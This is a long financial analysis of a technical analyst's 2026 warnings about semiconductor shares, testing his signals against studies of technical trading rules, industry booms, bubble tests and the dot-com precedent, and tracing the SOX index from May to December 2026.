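The ten best shares of a year, picked in hindsight, have a high average return even in an ordinary year. Suppose the yearly returns of 100 shares follow a bell curve with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the ten best shares gain about 80% on average. If the standard deviation doubles to 80 points, they gain about 150%, although the mean return is still 10%.

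The top-ten average can rise because the gap between strong and weak companies has widened, even without a general boom. Krinsky chose the 1999 winners in the same way, so his method alone doesn't explain why the 2026 figure was higher. But the 784% figure doesn't show how a typical share had performed.

The starting date also raised the figure. Krinsky's year began about a month after chip shares hit a low in April 2025, so the gain includes recovery from the earlier fall as well as the boom that followed. Real Investment Advice observed that the hardest-hit shares had since risen the most. Micron was up 777% over the year to 8 May and nearly 1,000% from its April 2025 low.

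### The forecast in index levels

A fall of 25% to 30% from the SOX's close on 6 May would have taken the index to between 8,031 and 8,605. The table compares these levels with others.

| | SOX level | Fall from 11,472.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Krinsky's smaller fall | 8,605 | 25% |
| High before the spring rally | 8,498 | 26% |
| Krinsky's larger fall | 8,031 | 30% |
| Low of 30 March | 7,142 | 38% |
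| 200-day average on 24 April | about 7,100 | 38% |
| A repeat of 2000–2002 | 1,836 | 84% |

Such a fall would have erased between two-thirds and four-fifths of the points the index had gained since 30 March, but still left it 12% to 20% above its March low.

Neither Dow Jones nor Subin reported how Krinsky arrived at 25% to 30%, or by what date he expected the fall. The old high of 8,498 lies just inside his range. Technical analysts often expect a fall to stop near a former high, because investors who missed the rise may buy when the price returns there.

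Krinsky may also have used moving averages. A price *x*% above its average has to fall by a fraction *x*/(100 + *x*) to return to it. For example, if the average is 100, a price 50% above it is 150 and has to fall by 50, or a third, to return to the average.

Real Investment Advice put the SOXX fund 34% above its 50-day average and 62% above its 200-day average on 8 May. Falling to the 50-day average would have meant a 25% drop (34/134), and falling to the 200-day average a 38% drop (62/162). If the SOX was about as far above its own averages, the smaller fall Krinsky warned of would have taken it roughly to its 50-day average, and the larger one would have left it well above its 200-day average.

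The gap between a price and its average can also close without the price falling. Each day the newest price enters the average and the oldest drops out, so if a price stays flat for 50 trading days, its 50-day average rises until it equals the price. Something similar happened to the SOX, which met its 50-day average without falling close to 8,605. It climbed back above the average on 9 July, according to Asianet Newsable, and the next day it closed at 12,967, 13% higher than on 6 May.

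The forecast is hard to test or use because it has no date. If the index first rises by a third, a 25% fall only returns it to where it began. The SOX ended June at about 14,250, some 24% above its close on 6 May. A 25% fall from there would have taken it to about 10,690. Someone who sold on 6 May and bought back at that level would have gained 7% before taxes and trading costs, although the forecast seemed to offer a chance to avoid a 25% loss.

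### The warning of 10 July

Krinsky kept writing about chip shares as they rose. In late May he noted that the SOX had gained 71% in nine weeks, a compound rate of about 6% a week.

On 10 July, Krinsky pointed out that the SOX had moved by at least 3%, up or down, on 15 of the previous 30 trading days while staying above its 200-day average. He said this had otherwise happened only in February and March 1999 and from February to July 2000. He granted that the signal had come too early in 1999, but added that drawdowns of at least 17% had followed it in 1995, 1997, 2000, 2020 and 2024.

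These two statements conflict, because if only 1999 and 2000 had as many large moves, the same signal cannot have appeared in 1995, 1997, 2020 and 2024. Krinsky may have used a looser threshold for the longer list or counted something else. BTIG was also watching a pattern in which the index, after a strong rally, is above its 50-day and 200-day averages but below its 20-day average.

The size of the expected fall also changed in the retelling. wallstreetONLINE's *Chipindex sendet Dotcom-Warnung* described a possible correction of up to 17%, but 17% was the smallest drawdown in Krinsky's list.

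The level implied by the 17% also depends on the starting point. A 17% fall from the 10 July close of 12,967, the index's level when Krinsky wrote, would take it to about 10,760, only 6% below its level at the time of the May warning. But a drawdown is measured from an earlier high, and the SOX had already lost more than 9% since the end of June. A 17% drawdown from the end of June would end at about 11,830, less than 9% below the 10 July close.

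This warning was much better timed than the one in May. The SOX fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, according to WTOP News' *7 Best Semiconductor Stocks for 2026* (2026).

### Evidence on technical signals

Krinsky's July list contains six cases, and a drawdown of at least 17% followed in five of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 36% to nearly 100%.

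The record is impressive only if the SOX seldom falls that far at other times. If a drawdown of 17% followed half of all dates, with or without the signal, luck alone would produce five or more successes in six cases 11% of the time. If such drawdowns followed only 30% of dates, the chance would be about 1%. Neither press account gives this background rate, or how long after the signal Krinsky kept looking for a drawdown. Large falls in the SOX are not rare, and the index had lost 16% between its winter high and 30 March. Without a time limit, a supporter could credit the signal with July's fall or with the 12.3% loss on 5 November that Cingari described in *Chip Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020*.

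Overlapping windows can make the evidence look larger than it is. A 30-day window that ends on Tuesday shares 29 of its days with the one that ends on Monday, so once a window contains 15 large moves, the windows after it are likely to contain nearly as many. The signals from February to July 2000 therefore belong to one episode.

#### What large daily moves predict

Large daily moves make a large drawdown more likely, even if they don't indicate which way the index will go. If half of all daily moves exceed 3% and the moves follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 4.4%. Over a month of 21 trading days, it grows by a factor of √21, to about 20%. An index that volatile, with no tendency to rise or fall, has about a 30% chance of closing at least 17% below its starting level at some point in the month. If the daily standard deviation is 2%, the chance is about 3%.

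By the same calculation, a rise of 17% is at least as likely as a fall of the same size. So Krinsky's count of large moves was a sound reason to expect wide swings in July, and perhaps to hold fewer chip shares, but a weaker reason to expect the index to fall.

#### Many possible signals

Krinsky's reported warnings used a different measure each time: a streak above the 20-day average in 2025, the ten best-performing shares in May, and a count of large moves in July. Each has a parallel in the dot-com years, but readers can't tell how many other measures had none. Technical analysts can choose from many signals, and the more they follow, the more likely a false alarm becomes. An analyst who follows 20 unrelated signals, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one that month.

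Researchers face the same problem when they test technical rules. In *Simple Technical Trading Rules and the Stochastic Properties of Stock Returns* (1992), William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron tested 26 rules on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986. The index rose at an annual rate of about 12% after buy signals from the moving-average rules and fell at about 7% after sell signals, before trading costs.

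Ryan Sullivan, Allan Timmermann and Halbert White then asked whether such results came from trying many rules and keeping the best. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (1999), they examined nearly 8,000 rules. After they corrected for having tried so many, the best rule still beat the market in the original period, but it did not do so reliably in the next ten years.

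These studies give little support to Krinsky's warning in May, even where their results favor technical analysis. A typical moving-average rule is to buy when a price is above its average. On 6 May the SOX was far above its 200-day average, so an investor following such a rule would have kept chip shares. Krinsky argued nearly the opposite, that the index was likely to fall because it had risen so far and so fast.

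#### Crashes after steep rises

Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied a question closer to Krinsky's in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They found 40 cases since 1926 in which a US industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares lost 40% or more at some point in the next two years. Falls of 25% or more must have been at least as common, so Krinsky's range was not an extreme forecast for an industry that had risen that steeply.

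On average, though, the 40 industries did not have unusually low returns afterwards. Many of those that did not crash kept rising, and their gains offset the losses of the others. Analysts at the US investment bank Jefferies made a similar point in July, wallstreetONLINE reported. Chip shares in the Russell 2000 had risen more in three months than they had just before the crash of 2000, but their returns after earlier jumps of that kind had been positive on average.

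Greenwood and colleagues also found that high volatility and a steepening price rise, among other features, helped to distinguish the industries that later crashed from those that did not. Chip shares had both in the spring and summer of 2026, so Krinsky's measures have some value as warnings of a crash. But 40 cases in nearly 90 years are a small sample, several came from the same few booms, and a two-year window is far too wide to identify a single day such as 6 May.

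## How far the comparison with the dot-com bubble holds

Krinsky was one of many to compare the spring rally with the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq Composite peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and fell 78%, to 1,114.11, by its low in 2002. It did not close at a new record until April 2015, as Fortune (2015) reported. The SOX fell further, by 84%.

### Chip shares and chip sales from 1998 to 2002

The SOX hit a low in October 1998, during the panic over the failing hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and reached a new high within months. It then moved sideways before rising sharply from around 500 in late 1999, according to TheStreet Pro. Chip shares peaked in March 2000.

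The chip business was still improving at that point. Growth in world chip shipments peaked in August 2000, five months after the shares, as 聯合新聞網 noted. Monthly sales kept rising even after growth began to slow, from $18.08 billion in August (Vision Systems Design, *Worldwide semiconductor sales slow to $10.49 billion in August 2001*, 2001) to $18.44 billion in September. Sales for all of 2000 rose 37% to a record $204 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest's *2000 was a banner year for the semiconductor industry, SIA reports*.

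The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, had forecast 22% growth in chip sales for 2001. By February 2001 customers held large stocks of chips, and the association warned that growth might slip to 10%, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported. Sales fell by 32%, to the $139 billion given in Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market*, which was about $85 billion below even the lowered forecast.

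In September 2001, monthly chip sales were 44.6% lower than a year earlier, according to Vision Systems Design. Semiconductor Digest (2002) reported that sales of chipmaking equipment fell 41% in 2001, from $47.7 billion to $28.1 billion, right after the industry's best growth year on record.

Sales growth first showed signs of slowing in the September 2000 figures, half a year after the shares peaked. Strong results such as AMD's in May 2026 therefore could not rule out a peak in chip shares.

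### The speed of the rise

The two periods are most alike in how fast chip stocks rose. The SOX rose 69% in April and May 2026, and the only other two-month period with so large a rise was January and February 2000, according to Axios' *AI boom in stocks is gaining momentum* (2026). The index gained 87.8% over the whole second quarter. That was its largest quarterly gain in records going back to 1994, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026), so it was larger than any quarterly gain during the dot-com boom.

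In 2000 the market peaked less than two weeks after the end of February, whereas the SOX gained a further 11% in June 2026, after the May rally.

Another gauge, the relative strength index, reached 85.5 for the SOX on 8 May on a weekly basis, the highest since March 2000, CNA reported. It compares a price's average gain with its average loss over a recent period, usually 14 weeks in the weekly version:

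relative strength index = 100 − 100 / (1 + average gain / average loss)

A reading of 85.5 means the average gain was about six times the average loss. Technical analysts call anything above 70 "overbought", although Steve Edwards of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management pointed out that a share can stay overbought for some time.

In early June the SOX was 69% above its 200-day moving average. *Strategist Defends Semiconductor Rally Despite Bubble Fears* (Phillips, 2026) reports that guests on an investment podcast called this unprecedented in 25 years. Those 25 years begin in June 2001, so the claim leaves out the dot-com bubble, the period to which the 2026 rally was being compared.

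TheStreet Pro compared the SOX's path from 2024 to 2026 with its path from 1998 to 2000. Both have a flat stretch that ends in a panic (over tariffs in 2025, over Long-Term Capital Management in 1998), a quick run to new highs, a pause and another rise. The paths then diverge. The index rose sharply in late 1999, but in early 2026 it first fell 16% by the end of March. Charts like these are weak evidence because whoever draws them can shift one line in time until it fits the other.

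### Share prices compared with profits

Investors paid much less for each dollar of expected profit in 2026 than they had in 2000. The Daily Upside put the Nasdaq-100's forward price-earnings ratio at 60 in 2000 and 32 during the AI boom. Micron's was only 8.9 in May 2026, compared with about 23 for the S&P 500, according to *「這次不一樣」是最危險的一句話！股市老手警告AI晶片狂潮失控* (莊, 2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article.

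| | Dot-com boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| SOX's fastest two months | at least +69% | +69% |
| Growth in world chip sales | +37% (2000) | +64% (forecast for 2026) |
| Nasdaq-100's forward price-earnings ratio | 60 | 32 |
| A leading supplier's price-earnings ratio | Cisco, above 150 | Micron, 8.9 |

Cisco sold networking equipment for the early internet and was briefly the world's most valuable company. Phillips contrasts its dot-com-era price-to-earnings ratio of more than 150 with ratios of 11 to 26, based on expected earnings, for the chip leaders of 2026. If the Cisco figure uses past earnings, the comparison overstates the gap, because a growing company's ratio is lower on expected earnings. In June 2026, Cisco traded at 43 times past earnings and 26 times expected earnings. Reducing 150 by the same proportion gives about 91, still more than three times the highest ratio among the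 chip leaders.

AMD was more expensive than Micron relative to its earnings. At its close on 6 May, it traded at 77 times its annualized adjusted first-quarter earnings and about 35 times Bank of America's forecast for its 2027 earnings. Its buyers were paying for several years of fast growth, as Cisco's had during the dot-com bubble.

莊 also points out that many of the big winners of the dot-com years made hardly any profit, while chipmakers in 2026 were reporting some of the best results in their history. The contrast is fair for online shops, but chipmakers in 2000 are a better comparison, and their sales were also at a record.

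Gartner expected world chip revenue to reach $1.3 trillion in 2026, CNA reported. If revenue then fell 32%, as it did in 2001, it would drop to about $880 billion. That would still be more than the roughly $790 billion of 2025, whereas sales in 2001 fell below their 1999 level. But investors who had bought expecting further growth would still lose a great deal.

#### Why a low ratio can mislead

A forward price-earnings ratio uses only one year of expected earnings, and in the memory business one year can be far from typical. In 2023 Micron had revenue of $15.5 billion and an operating loss, which made the ratio useless, though the shares would have been an excellent buy. By May 2026 analysts expected revenue of $107 billion for the fiscal year, and the shares looked cheap by this measure even after rising 770% in twelve months.

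Suppose a memory maker earns $10 a share at the top of the cycle and its shares cost $89. If earnings drop to $1 a share and the price doesn't change, the price-to-earnings ratio rises from 8.9 to 89.

If shareholders receive all the earnings and want a return of 10% a year, earnings of $10 a year forever are worth $100. Buyers who pay $89 are therefore assuming that profits will stay close to their peak for good. The table shows what the share is worth if peak profits last only three years.

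| Earnings per share after three years at $10 | Value of the share today |
|---|---|
| $8.50, then flat | $89 |
| $6, then growing 3% a year | $89 |
| $5, then flat | $62 |
| $1, then flat | $32 |

On these assumptions, even investors buying Micron at 8.9 times earnings needed the company to break with the industry's history and keep more than half of its peak profits. They had some grounds to expect that. Micron's five-year contracts protect part of its revenue, and its sales for the fiscal year came to more than $133 billion, well above what analysts had expected in May.

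### How customers pay for the build-out

In the late 1990s, many telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to build networks. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent some of them money to buy the equipment. This practice, called supplier financing, adds to sales during a boom. When the customers ran out of money, the suppliers lost the orders and the loans.

The biggest buyers of AI chips are financially much stronger than those companies were. In July 2026 Bank of America expected the large cloud companies to spend $1.15 trillion on capital projects in 2027, up 35% from about $850 billion in 2026, according to Webull's *Chip Stocks Are Having Their Worst Month Since 2008*. Most of these companies have other profitable businesses and can pay for much of this spending from their own cash flow.

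Large technology companies had begun to borrow more, however. They sold $141 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with $127 billion in all of 2024, and their cash balances had shrunk almost to the level of a typical company's, according to Robinhood. The broker considered this worth watching but not yet alarming, because the companies' debts were low relative to their size. Bank of America's growth figures imply capital expenditure of about $480 billion in 2025, so the new debt could have funded less than a third of it.

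Customers of the four largest cloud companies had also signed contracts for more than $2 trillion of services not yet delivered. Microsoft accounted for $627 billion of this, but it expected to book only a quarter of that as revenue within a year. The rest depends on whether customers can pay later, and some of the largest customers are AI developers such as OpenAI.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, warn of circular financing, a modern form of supplier financing in which money goes from a supplier to a customer and back. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns shares that it values at $10 billion. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, its net spending is only $3 billion. But if the developer fails, the shares become worthless and the orders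 stop at the same time, much as happened to Lucent. The share rights that AMD and Qualcomm gave to large customers are a milder version, since those customers receive part of the purchase price back in shares.

However they are financed, AI data centers also have to earn back their cost. A skeptic quoted by The Daily Upside estimated that their yearly depreciation (the value they lose as they age) is twice their revenue, and that revenue would have to grow about tenfold to cover it. Tenfold growth would be needed only if about a fifth of revenue were left after other costs. If half were left, fourfold growth would be enough, so the estimate depends heavily on how profitable AI services become.

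In Bank of America's July survey of fund managers, 48% named cloud companies' AI spending as the most likely source of a credit crisis, according to Webull, and 82% called owning chip shares the market's most crowded trade.

Borrowing is much less important now than it was in 2000, which is the best reason to expect a milder fall. But chipmakers are still exposed to a cut in spending, because a cloud company with plenty of cash can cancel an expansion as quickly as one that has run out.

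### How often industry booms end in a crash

The dot-com boom is only one precedent. Of the 40 US industry booms in the study by Greenwood and colleagues, 21 ended in a crash (a fall of at least 40%) within two years. To count as a boom, an industry's shares had to double and beat the market by 100 percentage points in two years, and be up at least 50% over five years. The five-year condition excluded recoveries from a slump.

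The researchers repeated the search with higher and lower thresholds, and with shares outside the United States:

| Two-year rise, both in total and beyond the market | Crashed, US industries | Crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period, whatever the rise | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

The last US figure is based on only 15 cases, and many of them overlap. Four of the 40 industries that doubled, including software and computer hardware, were part of the same dot-com boom. The 107 foreign cases at the 100% threshold offer some reassurance, but they overlap with one another and with the US cases.

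Volatility explains only part of the pattern, because it should make both large rises and large falls more common. But after a 100% run-up, only 18% of the US industries beat the return on safe government debt by another 40 percentage points within two years.

#### Whether the SOX met the threshold

The SOX rose 152% in the two years to the end of May 2026, from about 5,100 to about 12,830. The S&P 500 rose 43% over the same period, from about 5,280 to about 7,550, so the SOX beat the market by about 109 percentage points. It also passed the five-year test easily.

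Chip shares only narrowly met the threshold. They would have missed it if the SOX had been 4% lower at the end of May. The closest match in the table is the 100% row, not the 150% row, and its crash rate is 53%.

The SOX is also an imperfect proxy for the study's industry portfolios, which weight companies by market value without a cap. Nvidia's share price rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, according to *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026). If Nvidia is counted at its full weight, chip shares may have crossed the threshold as early as 2024. The two-year window would then have started long before the spring rally, which would make the study harder to use as a warning.

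Even if the SOX had fallen 40% from its level at the end of June, enough to count as a crash in the study, it would have been at about 8,550, just above its high before the spring rally.

#### How poorly the timing can be predicted

Even in the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices rose for another five or six months on average after the industry first met the threshold, gaining a further 30%. If an index meets the threshold at 100, rises to 130 and then loses 40%, it ends at 78. An investor who sold at 100 would end up better off than one who held throughout, but would first miss a 30% gain.

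Outcomes varied widely around the averages. In nine of the 21 cases the fall began within three months, and these industries lost 41% on average in the first year. The other twelve gained 22% on average in that year. Technology shares in Germany met the threshold 23 months before their peak in 2000, while those in Switzerland met it at their peak. US health shares met it in April 1978 and rose by more than 65% a year for the next three years.

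In the study's US data, sales growth did not help distinguish the booms that crashed from those that didn't, though chipmakers' fast-growing sales were the most common defense of the 2026 rally. Heavy sales of new shares did help, and so did volatility and accelerating price rises, both of which chip shares showed in 2026. A larger price rise among an industry's younger companies also helped, but this fits 2026 less well than 2000 because Intel, Micron and AMD are all decades old.

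### Tests for explosive prices

Economists also look for bubbles in the shape of the price curve. Wang and Chen write a share price as *P* = *F* + *B*, where *F* is the value of the profits investors can reasonably expect and *B* is the bubble. Nobody can observe *F* directly, but in the simplest theory, people hold on to an overpriced share only if they expect *B* to keep growing at the return they require, so *B* has to grow exponentially. An ordinary share price behaves more like a random walk, in which past rises are almost no help in predicting the next move.

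The usual test estimates this equation:

price this week = *μ* + *δ* × price last week + random change

If *δ* is 1, the price follows a random walk. If *δ* is greater than 1, the price is explosive, and its gains grow as it rises. At a *δ* of 1.02, a gap between the price and its starting level doubles about every 35 weeks.

A boom and the crash after it can cancel out in a single estimate, so Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu repeat the estimate over many periods with different start and end dates and take the highest result. They report a bubble when that result is higher than a random walk would likely produce.

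Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) used this method in *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom* and found a bubble in the Nasdaq from December 2022 to January 2025. They also found bubbles in all of the seven largest US technology companies except Apple. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), again found clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven, with Nvidia prominent among them.

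#### False alarms from volatility

Sarkar and Wells think that tests of this kind indicate bubbles too easily. An older version assumes that share prices have constant volatility, so it can indicate a bubble when prices have only become more volatile. When they applied it to twelve AI-related companies for 2022 to 2026, it indicated a bubble in eleven. Their own test, which allows volatility to change, indicated a bubble in six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron.

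Unlike Basele and colleagues, it found no bubble in the Nasdaq as a whole between 2020 and 2026. It dated Nvidia's bubble to 2024 and treated it as over. It found ongoing bubbles in two chipmakers, starting in September 2025 for TSMC and October 2025 for Micron. Their threshold allows about one false alarm in ten, so one or two of the six could be due to chance.

The same test dates the start of the dot-com bubble in the Nasdaq to April 1995, almost five years before the peak, and its end to September 2000, six months after the peak. Someone who sold Nasdaq shares in April 1995 would have missed nearly all of the boom.

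#### False alarms from real technology

A stronger objection to all these tests is that a share price can look explosive even when nobody has paid too much. Suppose investors learn of a technology that will make profits grow unusually fast a few years from now. As those years approach, the present value of the extra profits rises and the share price accelerates.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated share prices of this kind without any speculation. The test by Phillips, Shi and Yu gave a false alarm in at least 93% of the samples, when it should have done so in 5%. Chen and colleagues then used data on productivity, computer investment and patents to estimate how much of the Nasdaq's actual rise came from technology, and tested only the remainder. They found a bubble in it between December 1999 and March 2000, but none from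 2020 to 2025.

This supports the view that the AI boom was different, but less strongly than it seems to, because a bubble can itself raise investment and patenting, and the method would then count part of the bubble as technology. The authors acknowledge this and treat the AI result as a limit on how large a bubble could be. Their data also end before the spring of 2026, when the SOX made most of its gains.

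Sarkar and Wells date Micron's bubble from October 2025, but within a year the company's quarterly revenue had grown nearly fivefold. Investors who drove up the price in late 2025 were at least partly anticipating profits that did arrive. The test cannot show whether they paid too much for those profits.

Wang and Chen conclude that some parts of the AI industry had bubbles and others did not. They place the large chip companies among the better supported parts because of their profits. They worry more about private AI developers and speculative data centers. But these developers and data centers are the chipmakers' customers, directly or through cloud companies. If investors stop financing them, chip orders will fall, and so will the profits that made chip shares look well supported.

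### Bank of America's bubble indicator

Bank of America publishes a Bubble Risk Indicator that runs from 0 (no risk) to 1 (extreme, bubble-like price movements). On 1 July 2026 it stood at 0.91 for the SOX, 0.82 for a fund of large technology companies and 0.69 for the Nasdaq-100, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

The score describes how the price has been moving, and doesn't account for whether profits justify that price. A score of 0.91 therefore does not mean a 91% chance of a crash. According to a note quoted in Økonomisk Ugebrev, the bank's strategists read high scores as a warning of large moves in both directions, with further gains as investors chase the trend and sharp setbacks along the way.

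The bank had changed its view over the previous year. In July 2025 its strategists said that one ingredient of a bubble, rising volatility, was missing. Volatility had increased in all nine of the big bubbles of the past century, but the S&P 500 was unusually calm, Goldstein reported in *Volatility suggests AI is not in a bubble*. In 2026 the bank saw the Nasdaq-100 and its volatility rising together, as they had in the dot-com bubble, according to Goyder (2026) in *'Bubble' Signal Flagged by BofA as Tech Stocks, Volatility Soar*.

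Greenwood and colleagues' results give this sign some independent support. The nine bubbles alone give it little support, because the bank picked only bubbles that had burst. The two statements also concern different indexes. Expected volatility in the S&P 500 was still falling in the month to early May.

### Warnings and defenses

Michael Burry told CNBC that the market felt like "the last months of the 1999 to 2000 bubble", as quoted in *I Traded the Dot-Com Bubble and This AI Frenzy Is Different* (DePorre, 2026). On 12 May he said he still held put options on the SOXX fund. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date, so Burry needed the fund to fall before his options expired. Past booms show how hard it is to time such a fall. DePorre adds that Burry had been predicting market peaks regularly for several years.

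Jim Cramer feared that investors would have to sell other shares to buy those of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic, which were all expected to go public. "There's not enough money around to sustain all these moves," he said, according to IBTimes UK. Heavy share sales by companies in the booming industry did precede many of the crashes that Greenwood and colleagues studied, but none of Cramer's three companies makes most of its money from chips. DePorre remembers that in 2000 Cramer himself recommended a list of internet-era "winners", few of which lasted.

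Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, was more careful, describing a risk without predicting a fall. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he could remember few rallies as fierce, and that chip shares had become the most direct way to bet on AI, which was driving the whole market.

DePorre, who traded through the dot-com boom, thought the mood was quite different. In 1999 people quit their jobs to trade shares and could not imagine a fall. In May 2026, he wrote, buyers were anxious and most planned to get out at the first sign of weakness. He expected any correction to be a long pause rather than a crash. But his description suggests otherwise, because a small fall can quickly become a large one if most buyers respond by selling.

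He also argued that the money was now going into physical assets such as data centers and memory factories, whereas in 1999 it went into software, advertising and companies like Pets.com. But money also went into telephone networks and chip factories at that time. Chipmakers spent $47.7 billion on equipment in 2000, and their shares still fell.

#### Denise Chisholm's case for chip shares

Denise Chisholm, a strategist at the fund company Fidelity, made the best-argued case for the rally. According to Phillips, she said that share gains at companies such as Nvidia and Micron matched their earnings growth, and that chip shares in a similar position had beaten the market over the next twelve months about 70% of the time. She told skeptics that prices might reflect something they didn't fully understand.

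Her first point holds over a year. Chip shares had roughly doubled by June, and analysts expected the earnings of chip companies in the S&P 500 to nearly double in 2026. It holds less well for the spring alone, when prices rose much faster than profit forecasts for the year.

Her 70% is consistent with the 53% crash rate, because an industry can beat the market for a year and crash in the next, as several did in the study. The odds don't reflect the size of the gains and losses. If chip shares beat the market by 10 points in seven cases out of ten and trail it by 30 in the other three, they trail it by 2 points on average.

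#### Ned Davis Research and the parallel with 1998

Analysts at Ned Davis Research, a US investment research company, found that chip shares had made similar jumps in 1998, 2001 and 2002, 聯合新聞網 reported. They considered 1998, two years before the dot-com bubble burst, the closest match. They thought the boom in chip demand might only be starting, because computing power was becoming basic infrastructure, like railroads or electricity, and was still scarce. But they also expected a bubble to form along the way.

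If 1998 is the right comparison, selling in May 2026 was far too early. But the other two jumps on the list came during the long fall after 2000, and buyers in 2001 still faced most of the bear market. Choosing 1998 depends on the judgment that demand was at an early stage, which share prices alone cannot confirm.

In May the company gave its clients four signs of a top to watch for:

- a large share of chip companies meet its definition of a bubble
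- the big cloud companies' forecasts of their capital expenditure grow more slowly
- memory shares turn from boom to decline
- shares fall sharply on good earnings

By early June, 聯合新聞網 judged that the last two signs had appeared. Memory shares had dropped, and Broadcom shares had fallen 12.6% one day and 7.9% the next after the company reported higher earnings than analysts expected. Broadcom is a doubtful example because its forecast was below expectations, so the news was mixed. Capital expenditure, the sign that matters most for chip sales, still pointed the other way in late July. Bank of America had just raised its forecast for the cloud companies' spending growth in 2026 from 68% to 78%.

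## What chip shares did from May to December 2026

The SOX kept rising for nearly seven weeks after Krinsky's warning. It closed at a record 14,634.72 on 22 June, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, and then lost more than 40% in five months.

| Date | SOX | Change from 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 11,472.75 | |
| 22 June (record close) | 14,634.72 | +27.6% |
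| 24 June | 13,458.19 | +17.3% |
| 30 June | about 14,247 | +24.2% |
| 2 July | 12,626.22 | +10.1% |
| July low | 10,445 | −9.0% |
| 27 August | 11,882.17 | +3.6% |
| 29 October | 11,518.20 | +0.4% |
| 5 November | about 9,011 | −21.5% |
| 13 November | 10,146.32 | −11.6% |
| 20 November | 8,408.59 | −26.7% |
| 23 November | about 9,588 | −16.4% |
| 2 December | 9,626.80 | −16.1% |
| 3 December | 10,002.29 | −12.8% |
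| 4 December | 9,362.48 | −18.4% |

The July low comes from Scherer's *Nach Übertreibung kehrt Realismus ein*, a chart analysis from the bank HSBC. It is probably a level reached during trading, not a close, because the same analysis puts the March low at 7,084, below that month's lowest close of 7,142. The figures marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes.

### Checking the close of 20 November

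Whether the index reached Krinsky's range of 25% to 30% depends on its close on 20 November. AskTraders reported a rise of 14.03% on the next trading day, then falls of 7.88% and 1.4%, ending at 8,708. Working back through those three moves gives:

8,708 / (0.986 × 0.9212 × 1.1403) = about 8,408

Nasdaq's own data agree, putting the close at 8,408.59, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). NDTV Profit's *CoreWeave Jumps 31%; Micron, Intel Up 15%-17% As Nvidia Reignites AI Trade* reported the index up 14.5% at 9,627.75 during trading on 23 November, which also implies a previous close of about 8,408.

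AskTraders' closing figure of 8,708 seems to be slightly wrong. 聯合新聞網 reported that the SOX gained 411.845 points in the next session, on 27 November, to close at 9,186.707, so the previous close must have been 8,774.86. The difference hardly matters for the check, because the 1.4% fall AskTraders reported matches its own closing figure.

### The falls of June

Broadcom's forecast set off the first large fall. On 4 June its shares lost more than 12% and Micron's nearly 8%, although Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each rose almost 2%, according to 中金在线's *道指收涨1.7%创新高 半导体板块表现分化* (2026). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large US companies, still rose 1.7% to a record that day. *Chip stocks fall after extended rally* (Capelouto, 2026) attributed the selling to new doubts about how long the AI spending boom could last.

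On Friday 5 June the SOX fell by about 10%. Broadcom's shares lost 7.9% that day, which would directly account for less than one percentage point of the index's fall even if the company had a 10% weight. Leveraged funds added to the selling, and SOXL alone had to cut its exposure by roughly $19 billion.

The index recovered quickly. It was up 7% during trading on Monday, with Intel up 12.7% and Micron up 10.4%, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨幅扩大至7% 美光、英特尔均涨超10%* (2026). It set its record close ten trading days after the fall.

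The day after the record, the SOX dropped 7% in early trading, as 第一财经 reported in *费城半导体指数重挫7%* (2026). The Korean stock market also plunged in late June, and Seoul's new leveraged funds probably made the losses worse. But shares in Seoul and New York react to each other overnight, so the fact that they fell together doesn't show which market started the decline.

The SOX closed 8% below its record on 24 June, based on figures from 鉅亨網. Micron rose by as much as 15% the next day. On 30 June shares in 28 of the index's 30 companies rose, and the SOX ended the first half of the year up 101.14%, according to 金融界's *道指再创新高，芯片股卷土重来，闪迪半年飙涨857%、费城半导体指数翻倍* (2026). That night Bernstein raised its price target for SanDisk from $1,700 to $3,000. SanDisk's shares had peaked at $2,354 on 25 June, and by 5 November they had fallen to $806.

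### July's fall and the partial recovery

In the first two trading days of July the SOX fell 11.4%, while the S&P 500 fell 0.2%. Investors had sold chip shares and moved to other sectors, according to NOWnews' *科技股領軍反彈！美股全面收紅 道瓊首度站上5.3萬點*. On 6 July the Dow closed above 53,000 for the first time. The shift out of chip shares was clearer than anything in May, when they and most of the rest of the market rose together.

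Memory shares led the fall in Asia, where SK Hynix lost half its value from peak to trough. Zhao estimates that most of that decline would have happened without the Korean leveraged funds. At its July low, the SOX was 29% below its June record but only 9% below its level on 6 May.

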